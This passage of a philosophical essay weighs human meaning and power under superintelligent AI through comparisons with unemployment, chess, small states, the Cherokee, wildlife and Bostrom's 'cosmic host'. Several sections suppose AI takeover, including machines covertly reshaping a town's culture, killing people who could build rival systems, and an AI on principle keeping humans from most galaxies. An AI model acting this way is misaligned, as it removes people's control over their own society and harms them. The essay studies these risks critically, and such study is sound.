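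Danaher could answer that players are free to change the rules. Chess tournaments ban computer assistance, and marathons ban bicycles. This works as long as people still admire whoever wins under the restrictions.

### When even practice is pointless

Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is about a "post-instrumental" world where human effort has no practical use. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem, which a good culture of leisure could solve. "Deep redundancy" is harder to live with because people don't need effort even for their own benefit. Tiny robots could exercise their bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit new skills and knowledge into their brains, so a woman who had practised the piano for ten years might play no better than a man who learned overnight.

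Bostrom is still optimistic. He expects the pleasure and beauty in such lives to be so great that they might make up for any lack of meaning. People could also have "artificial purpose", and the AI could design challenges that fully used their improved abilities. The Independent reports that he compares this to climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do but people find meaningful.

Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life has to produce anything of value. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, it does, so a life in Bostrom's utopia would lack something essential. Bostrom suggests that it may be enough to be a good person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh extra pleasure against missing meaning. The second gap matters more to anybody deciding whether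 to build such a world, because Bostrom admits that something may be missing and we can't tell how much extra pleasure would make up for it.

Part of the answer may again be that a life can be meaningful without being important. Kahane describes a decent person who faces hardship bravely and brings up a flourishing family. Her life is admirable and meaningful, though strangers have no particular reason to hear about it. The townspeople could live much as she does, though they would face little hardship unless they chose it.

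### Useful to one another

Teslo finds hardly any satisfying answers to how people might remain useful to one another after machines permanently replace their labour. Bostrom offers at least a partial answer, which he calls "sociocultural entanglement". It includes caring for someone you love and making a present by hand to express what you feel. A machine could make a better scarf than the one your grandmother knitted, but it wouldn't be from her. Nor could a machine replace an apology from the person who insulted you or your brother's memory of sharing a bedroom with you.

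Services like these are safe from competition only while people want them from one another. If a widower finds a machine more patient than his daughter, he may stop phoning her, and she will lose someone who needed her. These services also don't help the doctor much. Her patients came to her because she could cure them, and most would have gone to a better doctor if they had known of one.

Zhou also values having a writing style of his own, and a machine that wrote better wouldn't make it any less his. He reports that the AI model Fable 5.2 can often recognise him as the author of his unpublished essays, or of a conversation with Claude after as few as ten or twelve messages. He has mixed feelings about losing his anonymity, but he is proud to have developed a way of writing that belongs to nobody else, even though he doesn't think he is the best writer in the world.

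He fears that people will stop developing their own styles. He now recognises Claude's voice in conference slides, pitches and videos by people who might once have sounded different from one another. But they chose to use Claude, and others can choose not to. A town whose people wrote their own letters would avoid this loss however clever its machines were.

### What unemployment does to people

Evidence about people who have lost their work goes back to the early 1930s, when the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed around the start of the Great Depression. The villagers had far more time to read, and the library stopped charging for loans, but they borrowed only about half as many books in 1931 as in 1929. This is some evidence against the idea that free time produces a flourishing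 culture of leisure, though the villagers' extreme poverty may also explain the decline.

Jahoda later argued that a job provides more than money. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, list the five other benefits in her theory: a structure for the day, social contact, activity, status, and "collective purpose", the sense of being useful to other people. In their meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, each of the five predicted mental health even after they controlled for the others and for money. Everything in the model together explained 19% of the variation in mental health.

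A sense of usefulness seems to matter, but it is only one of six factors that together explain 19% of the variation. The link may also run partly the other way, since people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. Employment was generally the best source of the five benefits, but the differences between employed people and homemakers were not statistically significant. This may be because homemakers have families who need them, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups are equally well off.

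The townspeople would be better off than the unemployed in several ways. They would have no money worries, and nobody would look down on them for being out of work, because everyone would be. A choir could give them company and a reason to get up on Thursdays. Danaher points out that people in basic income experiments have not become idle when given money without conditions, and tended to invest in themselves and their families.

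In other ways, the townspeople would be worse off. A miner who loses his job can look for another, coach the local football team or mind his grandchildren while their parents are at work. A recipient of basic income can study nursing and then look after patients. In the town, a machine could do all of this better. Studies of unemployment compare people who have lost one way of being useful with people who still have it. Both groups live in a society that needs a great deal of human work, so the studies can't show how people would feel if nobody needed any.

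### What happened to chess and Go

Chess provides more cheerful evidence, because people have kept playing it long after computers surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and ordinary laptops can now beat any human. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although many of them rarely play, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* account for much of the recent growth.

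In Go, machines also seem to have made people better players. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used an AI to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose significantly after programs overtook humans, and players more often tried moves that nobody had played before.

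However, an average of professional games is poor evidence about people who leave the profession. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. Some children who might once have devoted their lives to Go may never have started, and they are hard to count.

Chess and Go are also games, and nobody's survival ever depended on a grandmaster's moves. The players' experience supports Danaher's claim that people can love a skill that machines have surpassed, but it is much weaker evidence about the doctor, who trained because sick people needed her.

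The players also lived in a society that still needed people for other work. A Go professional could teach beginners, and her sister might be a surgeon whose patients needed her. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* describes David Duvenaud's warning that AI could outcompete humans in every part of society. AI would then also be a better teacher than the Go player and a better surgeon than her sister.

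If people turned out to be miserable when nobody needed them, a superintelligence might be able to change that too. Yudkowsky suggests that new human-level minds could have a different emotional make-up, so that they didn't mind living alongside greater ones. Perhaps an AI could change existing people in the same way and take away the doctor's wish to be needed. She would probably be happier afterwards, but she might refuse, just as a widow might refuse a pill that stopped her missing her husband.

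## The comparison with small states and ordinary citizens

The doctor has never mattered much to the world outside her hospital. Most people don't matter much to the wider world either, and few of them call that a catastrophe. Iceland's roughly 390,000 people have almost no say over what China and the United States do, and they don't seem to mourn it. If irrelevance is already normal, perhaps being irrelevant to machines would be no great loss.

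### The median person

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this case at length in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), which describes the life of a typical person. If she left her job, someone much like her would fill it. A recession that she neither caused nor understands may take away her chance of owning a home. Her vote almost never decides an election, and if it did, the winner might ignore his promises. Nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones, or whether her job should move abroad. Even her children get many of their beliefs from elsewhere. Yet she is reasonably happy, because she finds meaning in her family and her hobbies. Millidge asks why she should care if AI systems replace the scientists, bankers and bureaucrats who never listened to her.

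Millidge doubts that anyone is in charge even now. A politician can change some laws but is helpless against cultural change, and a technology billionaire has little influence over the world economy. Humanity also has no working way to pass on its values, which have changed dramatically even in the past hundred years. On this view, humans would not lose control to AI, because they don't have it now. The typical person might even be better off, much as the descendants of aristocrats have less power than their ancestors did but don't die of smallpox.

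This is a good account of how a typical person's days would feel, but it considers people one at a time. A voter who sold her vote for ten dollars would lose almost nothing, since one vote is very unlikely to change the result. If everyone sold their votes to the same buyer, he would control the government. In 1893 nearly 32,000 women in New Zealand signed petitions for the right to vote. Any one of them could have stayed at home without affecting the outcome, but together they helped win the vote that year. Millidge concedes that disempowerment is "certainly very bad" for a unified humanity, and is right that humanity isn't unified. But the women of New Zealand weren't unified either, and many opposed the petitions.

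A tiny influence also differs from none. Suppose a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth an expected $3,000 to the country, which justifies spending an hour in a queue. The townspeople's votes have no chance of changing how the machines run the planet.

### Two small countries

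Small states make a better comparison, because the people of a small state such as Iceland have little power over the world even when they all act together. Writers on AI have hardly developed the idea, except as a joke. *Surrendering with dignity*, a forum post, proposes that AI should get the universe and humans should get Iceland, and raises the question of how much bargaining power it would take to secure the fishing rights. The analogy deserves more serious treatment. Iceland has no army and Luxembourg has a very small one, but both are rich, free and peaceful, and run their own affairs.

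Small states haven't always been safe, however. On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded Luxembourg and Britain invaded Iceland. Both countries were neutral, and the great powers had guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality in 1867. Luxembourg recovered its independence because larger countries defeated Germany.

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, one state died every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. According to Fazal's *State Death*, nearly half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 have since disappeared, some by merging voluntarily.

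*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival might prefer the buffer to stay independent, but neither can trust the other to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in this way between 1772 and 1795. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival.

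Exact counts depend on what qualifies as a state. Study notes on the 2004 paper, on the website Knowt, list 50 deaths among 202 states. Of those deaths, 35 were violent, which is about 17% of all the states, compared with a quarter in Fazal's later essay. According to the notes, a buffer state's risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states, and the risk after 1945 was about 6% of what it had been before. The notes are second-hand, but the direction of both results matches Fazal's own summary.

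The finding about power is the best evidence for taking comfort from small states, since it suggests that weakness alone is not what destroys them. The finding about buffers is less comforting, because a country caught between rival great powers may be the first they take, although people often say that such rivalry protects small states. Humans living between two rival superintelligences might survive, as Switzerland did, or be carved up, as Poland was.

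### Why conquest became rare

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro compiled 254 possible conquests between 1816 and 2014, including seizures of only part of a country. *How war became a crime* (2022) reports that the average state had a 1.33% chance of losing territory in any year before 1928, and the average loss was about 295,000 square kilometres. After 1948 the chance was 0.17% and the average loss about 15,000 square kilometres. Multiplying the chance by the average loss shows that the average state's expected loss fell from roughly 3,900 square kilometres a year to about 25.

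Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United Nations Charter made into law. Strong states had selfish reasons to support it. Their leaders wanted to avoid another world war, and they knew that disputes over land had caused most wars. The United States also championed the norm after finishing its own expansion across North America. Nuclear weapons made great-power war more dangerous, and trade let countries buy resources they might once have seized.

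The norm protects less than it seems to. The political scientist Dan Altman collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and found that large conquests have waned but small seizures have persisted, usually by states that grab a little land and then try to avoid a war over it (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Powerful states have also found other ways to control weak ones. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and left the borders unchanged. Fazal notes that foreign powers have replaced other countries' leaders more often since 1945, because annexation is no longer an easy option.

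Even this limited protection is weakening. The number of armed conflicts between states rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025, and SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026) describes the norm against conquest as "under severe strain". *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) partly blames President Trump's threats to take territory by force for the norm's decline. Small countries have been able to feel safe for about eighty years, and the strongest states can end that safety.

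Small states rely on more than norms. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, argue that small states need "shelter" from larger states and international organisations to prosper. *A theory of shelter* distinguishes three kinds. Political shelter includes military help and a rule-based order, and economic shelter includes loans and access to markets. Societal shelter, which Iceland got largely from the other Nordic countries, helps a small society keep up with ideas and skills from abroad.

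A protector can also leave. The United States closed its military base in Iceland in 2006, and it refused to help when Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, as Thorhallsson (2018) recounts in *A small state in world politics*. Iceland borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours instead, but the people of the town may have no other protector to turn to.

### What a vast gap in ability would change

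*Small states shelter diplomacy* explains that small states can keep a fairly high degree of sovereignty because shelter also benefits those who provide it, though it calls the theory underdeveloped and in need of testing. For example, in the last of the fishing disputes known as the "cod wars", Britain sent warships in 1975 and 1976 to protect its trawlers in waters that Iceland claimed. Iceland threatened to close the base at Keflavik, which NATO needed to track Soviet submarines, and Britain gave way.

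A superintelligence would not need Keflavik, because it could build something better elsewhere if it wanted to listen for submarines. Luxembourg may not stay safe either, if its usefulness is what protects it. Even before that, some countries could stop being useful to others. A Forethought article on "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea warns that superintelligence might let the United States produce roughly 99% of the world's output. It advises these countries to bargain now, while the United States still needs their help against China. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the policy researcher questions whether a country without access to the most advanced AI could still count as sovereign.

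People in small states are also about as clever as people in large ones. The United States has nearly 900 times as many people as Iceland, but its diplomats are not 900 times as skilled. In an earlier cod war, the Icelandic coastguard invented a simple hooked cutter that sliced through the cables of British trawling nets, and the Royal Navy found this hard to prevent. People in a small country can read a large one's newspapers, guess what its leaders want and sometimes outwit them.

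This rough equality of minds may explain much of Fazal's finding that power hardly predicts survival. A conqueror has to station soldiers among people who can plan as well as they can. Fazal reports that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. Poland reappeared in 1918 after 123 years. Resistance might never get that far against a superintelligence, which could foresee most plots and would need no human soldiers. Fazal found that weak human states often survive strong ones, but we can't infer from her data what would happen if one side were as far ahead of the other as an adult is of a toddler.

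Small states can also grow, or join together. Singapore was poor at independence in 1965 and is now one of the richest countries. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, but three of its politicians have been president of the European Commission, which runs the European Union from day to day. So Luxembourgers help to decide how a continent works, if not the whole world. The townspeople could do something similar only if the machines let them become far more intelligent or gave them seats they couldn't win themselves.

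Loyal AI representatives might sit in those seats, but an example from the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay on gradual disempowerment suggests why that arrangement might not last. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests. But those humans can't always make money as well as the others, because they have to look after the monkeys. Over time they become a small and fairly powerless group. A coalition in which one member is useful and the other only needs protection is weaker than one between Luxembourg and Belgium, where both contribute.

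The norm against conquest might do better than the other protections because it doesn't require the weak to be useful. Superintelligences that feared war with one another could agree to leave each other's territory alone, for the same selfish reasons great powers had after 1945. But Fazal, in Defense One's *Arming Ukraine and 'The Return of Conquest?'* (2022), calls the norm "kind of a club good", meaning that it assures its members' existence.

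History gives little reason to assume that the strong will accept the weak as members of their community. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, whose leaders took this as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never opened embassies there, and it later conquered them. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with only commercial treaties were more likely to cease to exist as states than those whose ties with the colonial powers included embassies and consulates. Machines might likewise make agreements with humans while accepting only one another as members of their community. If there is only one superintelligence, there will be no such community for humanity to join.

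### The Cherokee Nation

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, another forum post, compares humanity with the Aboriginal Australians, whose land British settlers seized. The Cherokee are a more revealing case, because they had much of what a disempowered humanity might ask for. Their treaties with the United States guaranteed their land, and American courts took those treaties seriously. By 1828 they also had a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script.

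Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land, which turned out to contain gold, and passed laws to abolish their government. The Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to block the laws. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall noted their claim that the laws would "annihilate the Cherokees as a political society". He added that it was hard to imagine a case more likely to excite a court's sympathy.

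But the Constitution let only a *foreign* nation bring such a case directly to the Supreme Court. In his opinion, Marshall instead described the tribes as "domestic dependent nations", related to the United States as a ward is to a guardian. They look to its government for protection and "rely upon its kindness and its power". The Court therefore did not decide whether Georgia had broken the law.

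The Court did decide a year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without the state's permission. Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following year, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce the Cherokee's rights. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land, against the wishes of their elected government, and the Senate approved it by a single vote. Soldiers began driving the rest of the nation west in 1838. About 16,000 people made the journey, now known as the Trail of Tears, and by a common estimate 4,000 of them died.

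The Cherokee's guaranteed status thus did little to protect them when they most needed it. They understood what was happening, hired excellent lawyers, had influential American allies and eventually got the ruling they wanted. But nobody was both able and willing to make the United States keep its word. The United States had the advantage in numbers and weapons, and an advantage in intelligence would presumably make a broken promise even harder to resist.

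But the case is an imperfect guide to superintelligence. Georgia's settlers wanted farmland and gold that the Cherokee already occupied, whereas machines with billions of galaxies might not need the land people live on. The United States also changed presidents and policies every few years, while an AI's character could be much steadier.

The status also proved useful in the long run. The Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens and its own elections and courts, and Marshall's doctrine is part of the legal basis for its self-government. A right that the strong ignore for a century may still help the descendants of the people who held it. But the status helped the Cherokee only once the United States had become more willing to honour it, which was too late for those who died on the way west.

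### A limited sphere or a remoulded society

A people can keep some of its land and still lose control over what sort of society it is, as the Cherokee did. At the end of the nineteenth century, Congress abolished their courts and had their common land divided into private plots, partly to make them live more like other Americans. For much of the period between 1907 and 1971, the US president appointed their chief.

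In an online forum exchange about this difference, one participant asked why disempowerment without extinction would be so bad, since most people are already powerless. Another replied that disempowerment could mean two quite different futures. In one, humans can never have the stars, but their civilisation develops in its own direction. In the other, AI systems mould human civilisation to their own taste and manipulate the people in it. The first participant then asked whether an average person, as opposed to a world leader, would notice much difference between the two.

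Iceland's example should reassure people about the first loss, at least if they care mainly about their own society. Icelanders have little influence abroad, but they decide what happens in their own country. When computers arrived, they coined the word *tölva*, from their words for "number" and "prophetess", instead of borrowing the English one. The example is less reassuring for someone who cares about the total value of the future, because that value still depends on what the machines do with the other galaxies.

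Iceland's example doesn't make the second loss look acceptable, because Icelanders have worked hard to avoid it. In 1964 sixty prominent citizens, fearing for the country's language and culture, petitioned parliament to confine the American base's television broadcasts to the base. Iceland started its own television service two years later. If Icelanders had to accept whatever the Americans broadcast, and the Americans had picked their parliament, Iceland would no longer be an example of a contented small country. It would be more like Hungary, whose borders stayed the same after the Soviet Union replaced its government in 1956.

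Millidge's example of the typical person is a better reply to the second loss. Other people already shape her tastes, her religion and her children's opinions, and she never agreed to most of it. If a recommendation algorithm picks her films, it may not matter to her whether a human or an AI designed it.

But influence runs in both directions. Teenagers invent slang that their grandparents end up using, and a village that dislikes a new fashion can ignore it. As Millidge also says, no single party is steering the whole culture towards a result it has chosen. A superintelligence could do that, and might know exactly which song or rumour would make the townspeople want what it intended. An average person might never notice, but that would hardly excuse it, because a husband who secretly reads and rewrites his wife's letters wrongs her even if she never finds out.

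It may also be hard to have the limited sphere without some of the remoulding. The machines supply the town's medicine, and perhaps most of its entertainment, and even a well-meaning choice about what to supply would change how people live. They could let the town vote on several options, but they would still have chosen the options and could probably predict the vote. The sixty Icelanders could watch American television, judge what it was doing to their country and ask parliament to act. The townspeople could protect their way of life in the same way only if they could tell which changes had come from the machines.

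## The comparison with other species and a larger cosmic order

If machines come to exceed people by as much as people exceed other animals, the history of those animals may be a better guide than the history of small states, because humans run small states like Iceland as well as large ones like the United States. Some writers on AI take the history of other animals as a warning, because many species now live only where people let them. Others find it reassuring, because almost no species ever controlled what happened to the world, and people now spend money to save some of those they endangered.

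### The gorilla problem

The warning's usual name, "the gorilla problem", comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the human line. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but as Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson, "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He doesn't want humans to end up in the same position with machines.

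In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell takes his reasoning from Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control. The argument is that our power over the world comes from our intelligence, so machines more intelligent than us will be more powerful too, and it is hard to see how we could keep power over them forever. But intelligence isn't always enough by itself. A clever person alone and unarmed in a forest has no power over a gorilla. People rule gorillas because they also have numbers, tools and knowledge built up over generations, though the machines that run the town already have all of those.

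Two things are wrong with the gorillas' position. They depend on us, and people shoot them and clear their forests. If we gave gorillas all the forest they could use, protected it perfectly and never changed our minds, they would still have only the future we allowed, but it is hard to say what they would be missing. Their real history shows that dependence is dangerous, but not that safe dependence is bad. Whether safe dependence is bad is the harder question for humans, because people make plans for their descendants and gorillas, as far as anyone knows, don't.

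Mountain gorillas have come closest to depending safely on humans. Only a little over 1,000 exist, but their numbers have grown under the care of rangers and vets. Rwanda charges most foreign tourists $1,500 each for a visit of about an hour.

### What human dominance did to other mammals

Ecologists often measure dominance by biomass, the total weight of a group's living members. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published widely cited estimates in 2018, and members of the same research group have since updated the figures for mammals. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans now make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. Farmed pigs weigh as much as all whales, dolphins, seals and sea otters combined. The figure for wild mammals is the least certain, because researchers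 have global population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Even so, the true share is very unlikely to reach 10%.

A group's share can fall because other groups grow, as happened to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, or because the group itself shrinks. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) makes it possible to separate these causes for wild mammals, whose share fell for both reasons. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their animals. Humans and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. If the total weight of wild mammals had stayed the same, their share would have fallen from a half to about 15%. But wild mammals also declined, to about 60 million tonnes by the Weizmann Institute's account, which reduced their share to 5%.

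Over a longer period the losses are greater. Ritchie (2021) estimates that the biomass of wild land mammals has fallen by 85% since the rise of humans. More than 178 species of large mammal died out in the last great wave of extinctions, though researchers still disagree about how much the climate contributed. The 85% figure relies on an educated guess about the original biomass, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored this uncertainty. If the ancient herds were bigger than usually estimated, people have displaced even more animals.

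Counts of extinct species look much less alarming than declines in population. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, reports that a little under 700 vertebrate species, out of tens of thousands, have been recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild over about 520 years. About 2% of marine mammal species have died out since the 1850s, but the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%. A species can therefore lose most of its members and still count as surviving. Whether it is comforting that humanity would probably "survive" depends partly on how many people would.

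Marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades, after most countries stopped commercial whaling. This is the best evidence for reading the comparison as reassuring, because a dominant species noticed the damage it was doing and partly stopped. But the conservation effort is small. The Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, about 0.15% of world output. Governments spent roughly two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm biodiversity.

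Even 0.15% could be generous on a cosmic scale, since 0.15% of the 4 billion reachable galaxies is 6 million. But conservation money has to cover every threatened species, and there may be about 8 million species on Earth. If machines divided the 6 million galaxies equally among all of them, humans would get three-quarters of a galaxy, which is still billions of times more than the town's single star. Someone who values resources linearly would call this a near-total loss, but almost anyone else would be delighted. This calculation assumes that machines would care about us as much as we care about other species, which is a separate dispute.

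### Useful, in the way, or neither

An average for all mammals doesn't show how differently people have treated different species. Cattle are useful, and they alone make up 38% of the weight of all mammals. They are one of the most successful large animals ever by numbers, but most beef cattle die before they are three, while a cow can live to twenty.

A species can also stop being useful to humans. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, when they pulled ploughs and delivery carts. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, about 3 million were left. Their numbers fell because owners stopped breeding them, not because anyone hated them.

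People killed other animals for getting in the way. Farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog, for killing their sheep, and from 1888 to 1909 the government paid bounties for more than 2,000 of them. It gave the species legal protection in 1936, 59 days before the last known thylacine died in a zoo in Hobart.

The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze, was neither useful to people nor much of a nuisance. People wanted the river for fish, shipping and electricity, and the dolphins drowned on hooks and in nets or lost their habitat. A search of the river in 2006 found none. But some animals that people never set out to help do well in the landscapes people make. Our World in Data reports that deer and boar account for almost half the weight of all wild land mammals.

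The doctor in the town resembles a horse in 1960, because machines have taken over her work. Once nobody needs human labour, most people would be in the baiji's position, because a civilisation that spans galaxies might want the town's sunlight even though it has no reason to resent the town. People who know how to build a rival superintelligence would be more like thylacines, since they could do real damage. A ruler might only have to keep them away from computers to remove this danger, much as a farmer can put up a fence. But Tasmania's government found it simpler to pay people to kill thylacines, and a ruler might likewise find it simpler to kill the people who threatened it.

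### Labradors and chimpanzees

Dogs have a better life than most animals under human rule, and people have long imagined themselves in a similar position under intelligent machines. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, pictured a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. In March 2015 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson asked Elon Musk whether a superintelligence would domesticate us. "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky," Musk replied, Motherboard reported. Mills writes that Musk has recently repeated the comparison.

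A lucky Labrador is warm, well fed and loved. The world has perhaps a billion dogs, including strays, and together they weigh as much as all the wild mammals on land. But people decided what dogs would be like. About a quarter of Labradors carry a genetic variant that makes them unusually hungry, which may be one reason they are so easy to train with treats. Tyson suggested that computers might likewise breed docile humans and eradicate violent ones (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’*). The descendants of those docile humans might be content, so the objection has to come from people now, who can compare what they are with what their owners would make of them.

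A pet also needs an owner who enjoys its company, and Musk no longer seems sure that machines would take such an interest. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, he compared humans to chimpanzees instead. *马斯克发出惊人预言*, from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), reports his argument that if there were a million times as much digital as biological intelligence, humans could hardly expect to control it, just as chimpanzees can't give orders to humans. He added that it might not bother to rule us either, since people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest.

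That is true of most people, but chimpanzees are still endangered because some people hunt them and others clear their forests. Musk hopes that an AI curious about the universe would prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets. Human curiosity brought Jane Goodall to Gombe to watch chimpanzees, but it also led medical researchers to infect captive ones with hepatitis.

Musk gives humans one practical role, as a backup in case superintelligence fails. *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a podcast in which he says that humans, the "chimpanzee tribe", would be civilisation's most reliable safety net. He reasons that humans have proved they can last on Earth, while nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. But this argument weakens the longer the machines run without a fault, and they could also make backups of themselves.

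### Sovereigns, citizens and residents

The Labrador and the chimpanzee stand in different relations to people, and the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think that justice requires different things for each. Their book *Zoopolis* (2011) applies ideas about human citizenship to animals. Every animal has a right that people not harm or kill it for their own benefit. Beyond that, as Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, explain, its rights depend on how it is related to human society:

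- Wild animals have sovereignty over themselves and their territory.
- Domesticated animals are citizens of a society they share with humans.
- "Liminal" animals, such as city squirrels and coyotes, are denizens: residents who live among people without joining in their society.

Donaldson and Kymlicka designed the scheme to protect animals from humans, but each status also describes a place that humans might have among machines.

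Sovereignty would give the townspeople the most independence. For wild animals, it means no more roads, mines or settlements on their land, and an end to pollution from outside. The equivalent for humans would stop the machines from expanding across Earth, and presumably from putting solar collectors between Earth and the Sun. Donaldson and Kymlicka insist on a right that outsiders' interests can't outweigh, because if a stronger group only has to count the weaker group's interests "for something", its desire for land will usually prevail, as it did when the United States forced the Cherokee off their land.

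But wild animals have no health insurance, and a public scheme could cover them only if people trapped them, regulated their food and trained them out of risky habits, which would destroy their freedom. Humans are easier to treat, since a sick person can walk into a clinic, but they may still face a milder trade-off between care and freedom. A sovereign humanity could buy or accept the machines' medicine, but the more its daily life depended on the machines, the less its independence would be worth.

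Citizenship would give people a right to the medicine and some say over how humans and machines live together. Donaldson and Kymlicka, in *Political Animals*, describe sanctuaries for former farm animals where people watch how the residents use the place and respond, perhaps by building a larger pond or more shade. They treat the animals' behaviour as proposals. A superintelligence could do this very well for the town, and might know that people wanted a second swimming pool before the council had decided whether to build one. But citizens have to fit in. Domesticated animals can share a society with people because people have socialised them to follow its rules, and here the machines would write most of the rules.

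Denizens get less of everything than citizens do. Donaldson and Kymlicka think a city may scare coyotes away from people but may not build a highway that cuts them off from what they need. People don't have to provide coyotes with schooling or play. Human denizens would likewise be free to live between the machines' installations and would have little to do with the machines.

Bauböck's reply, *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, points out that none of the three statuses makes animals the political equals of humans. States make international law together, and wild animals would have no part in that. Cows might help to shape life in a sanctuary, but a parliament they can't take part in would still decide what the sanctuary was allowed to do. Denizens live under a government they had no part in authorising. Bauböck accepts this for squirrels, but notes that liberal democracies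 have come to regard it as a problem for human residents unless they can eventually become citizens.

He explains the difference by saying that large-scale politics takes knowledge and skills that people can learn and animals can't. Whether humans would qualify as equals among superintelligences depends on what a citizen must be able to do. The townspeople qualify if a citizen needs only enough understanding to form a view and argue for it, however much cleverer the machines are. But if she must be able to follow the business of government, the townspeople may be as unable to do so as animals are to follow human politics.

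*Zoopolis* therefore offers the townspeople a good deal of protection but almost no power beyond their own affairs. It describes what people owe animals, and no government has come close to adopting it. Donaldson and Kymlicka admit that it may seem utopian. The comparison with animals is far less comforting because humans have never treated them this way.

### Greater powers than ours

All this assumes that humans now hold the top position and would lose it to machines. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans have probably never held it. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of ancient civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

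Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists because there are several independent ways it could. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories imply a vast number of other universes. If we live in a simulation, somebody runs it. His list also includes the superintelligences that humans may build in future, but only the other possibilities support the claim that we are *already* a minor party.

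The members of the host might have norms, as countries do. They could develop these by dealing with one another directly or, if they are too far apart, by predicting what the others would do and acting accordingly. Bostrom thinks we would have prudential reasons to respect such norms, since the host might treat us according to how we behave. He also thinks we would have moral reasons, just as a strong man who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open should leave it open, even though nobody could stop him from shutting it. Similarly, a guest should follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd.

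He concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in what it takes for itself. It may be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail everywhere, and selfish to care only about human welfare. He expects the cosmic norms to settle how much influence each civilisation gets. They might give one vote to each person or one to each unit of energy, and we shouldn't just pick the system that suits us. An AI that took this seriously might, on principle, keep humans from controlling most of the reachable galaxies.

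If Bostrom is right, some of the galaxies we would lose may never have been ours to take. He observes that most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. He thinks these modest preferences could make humans agreeable neighbours, and that the host might therefore want us to solve AI alignment.

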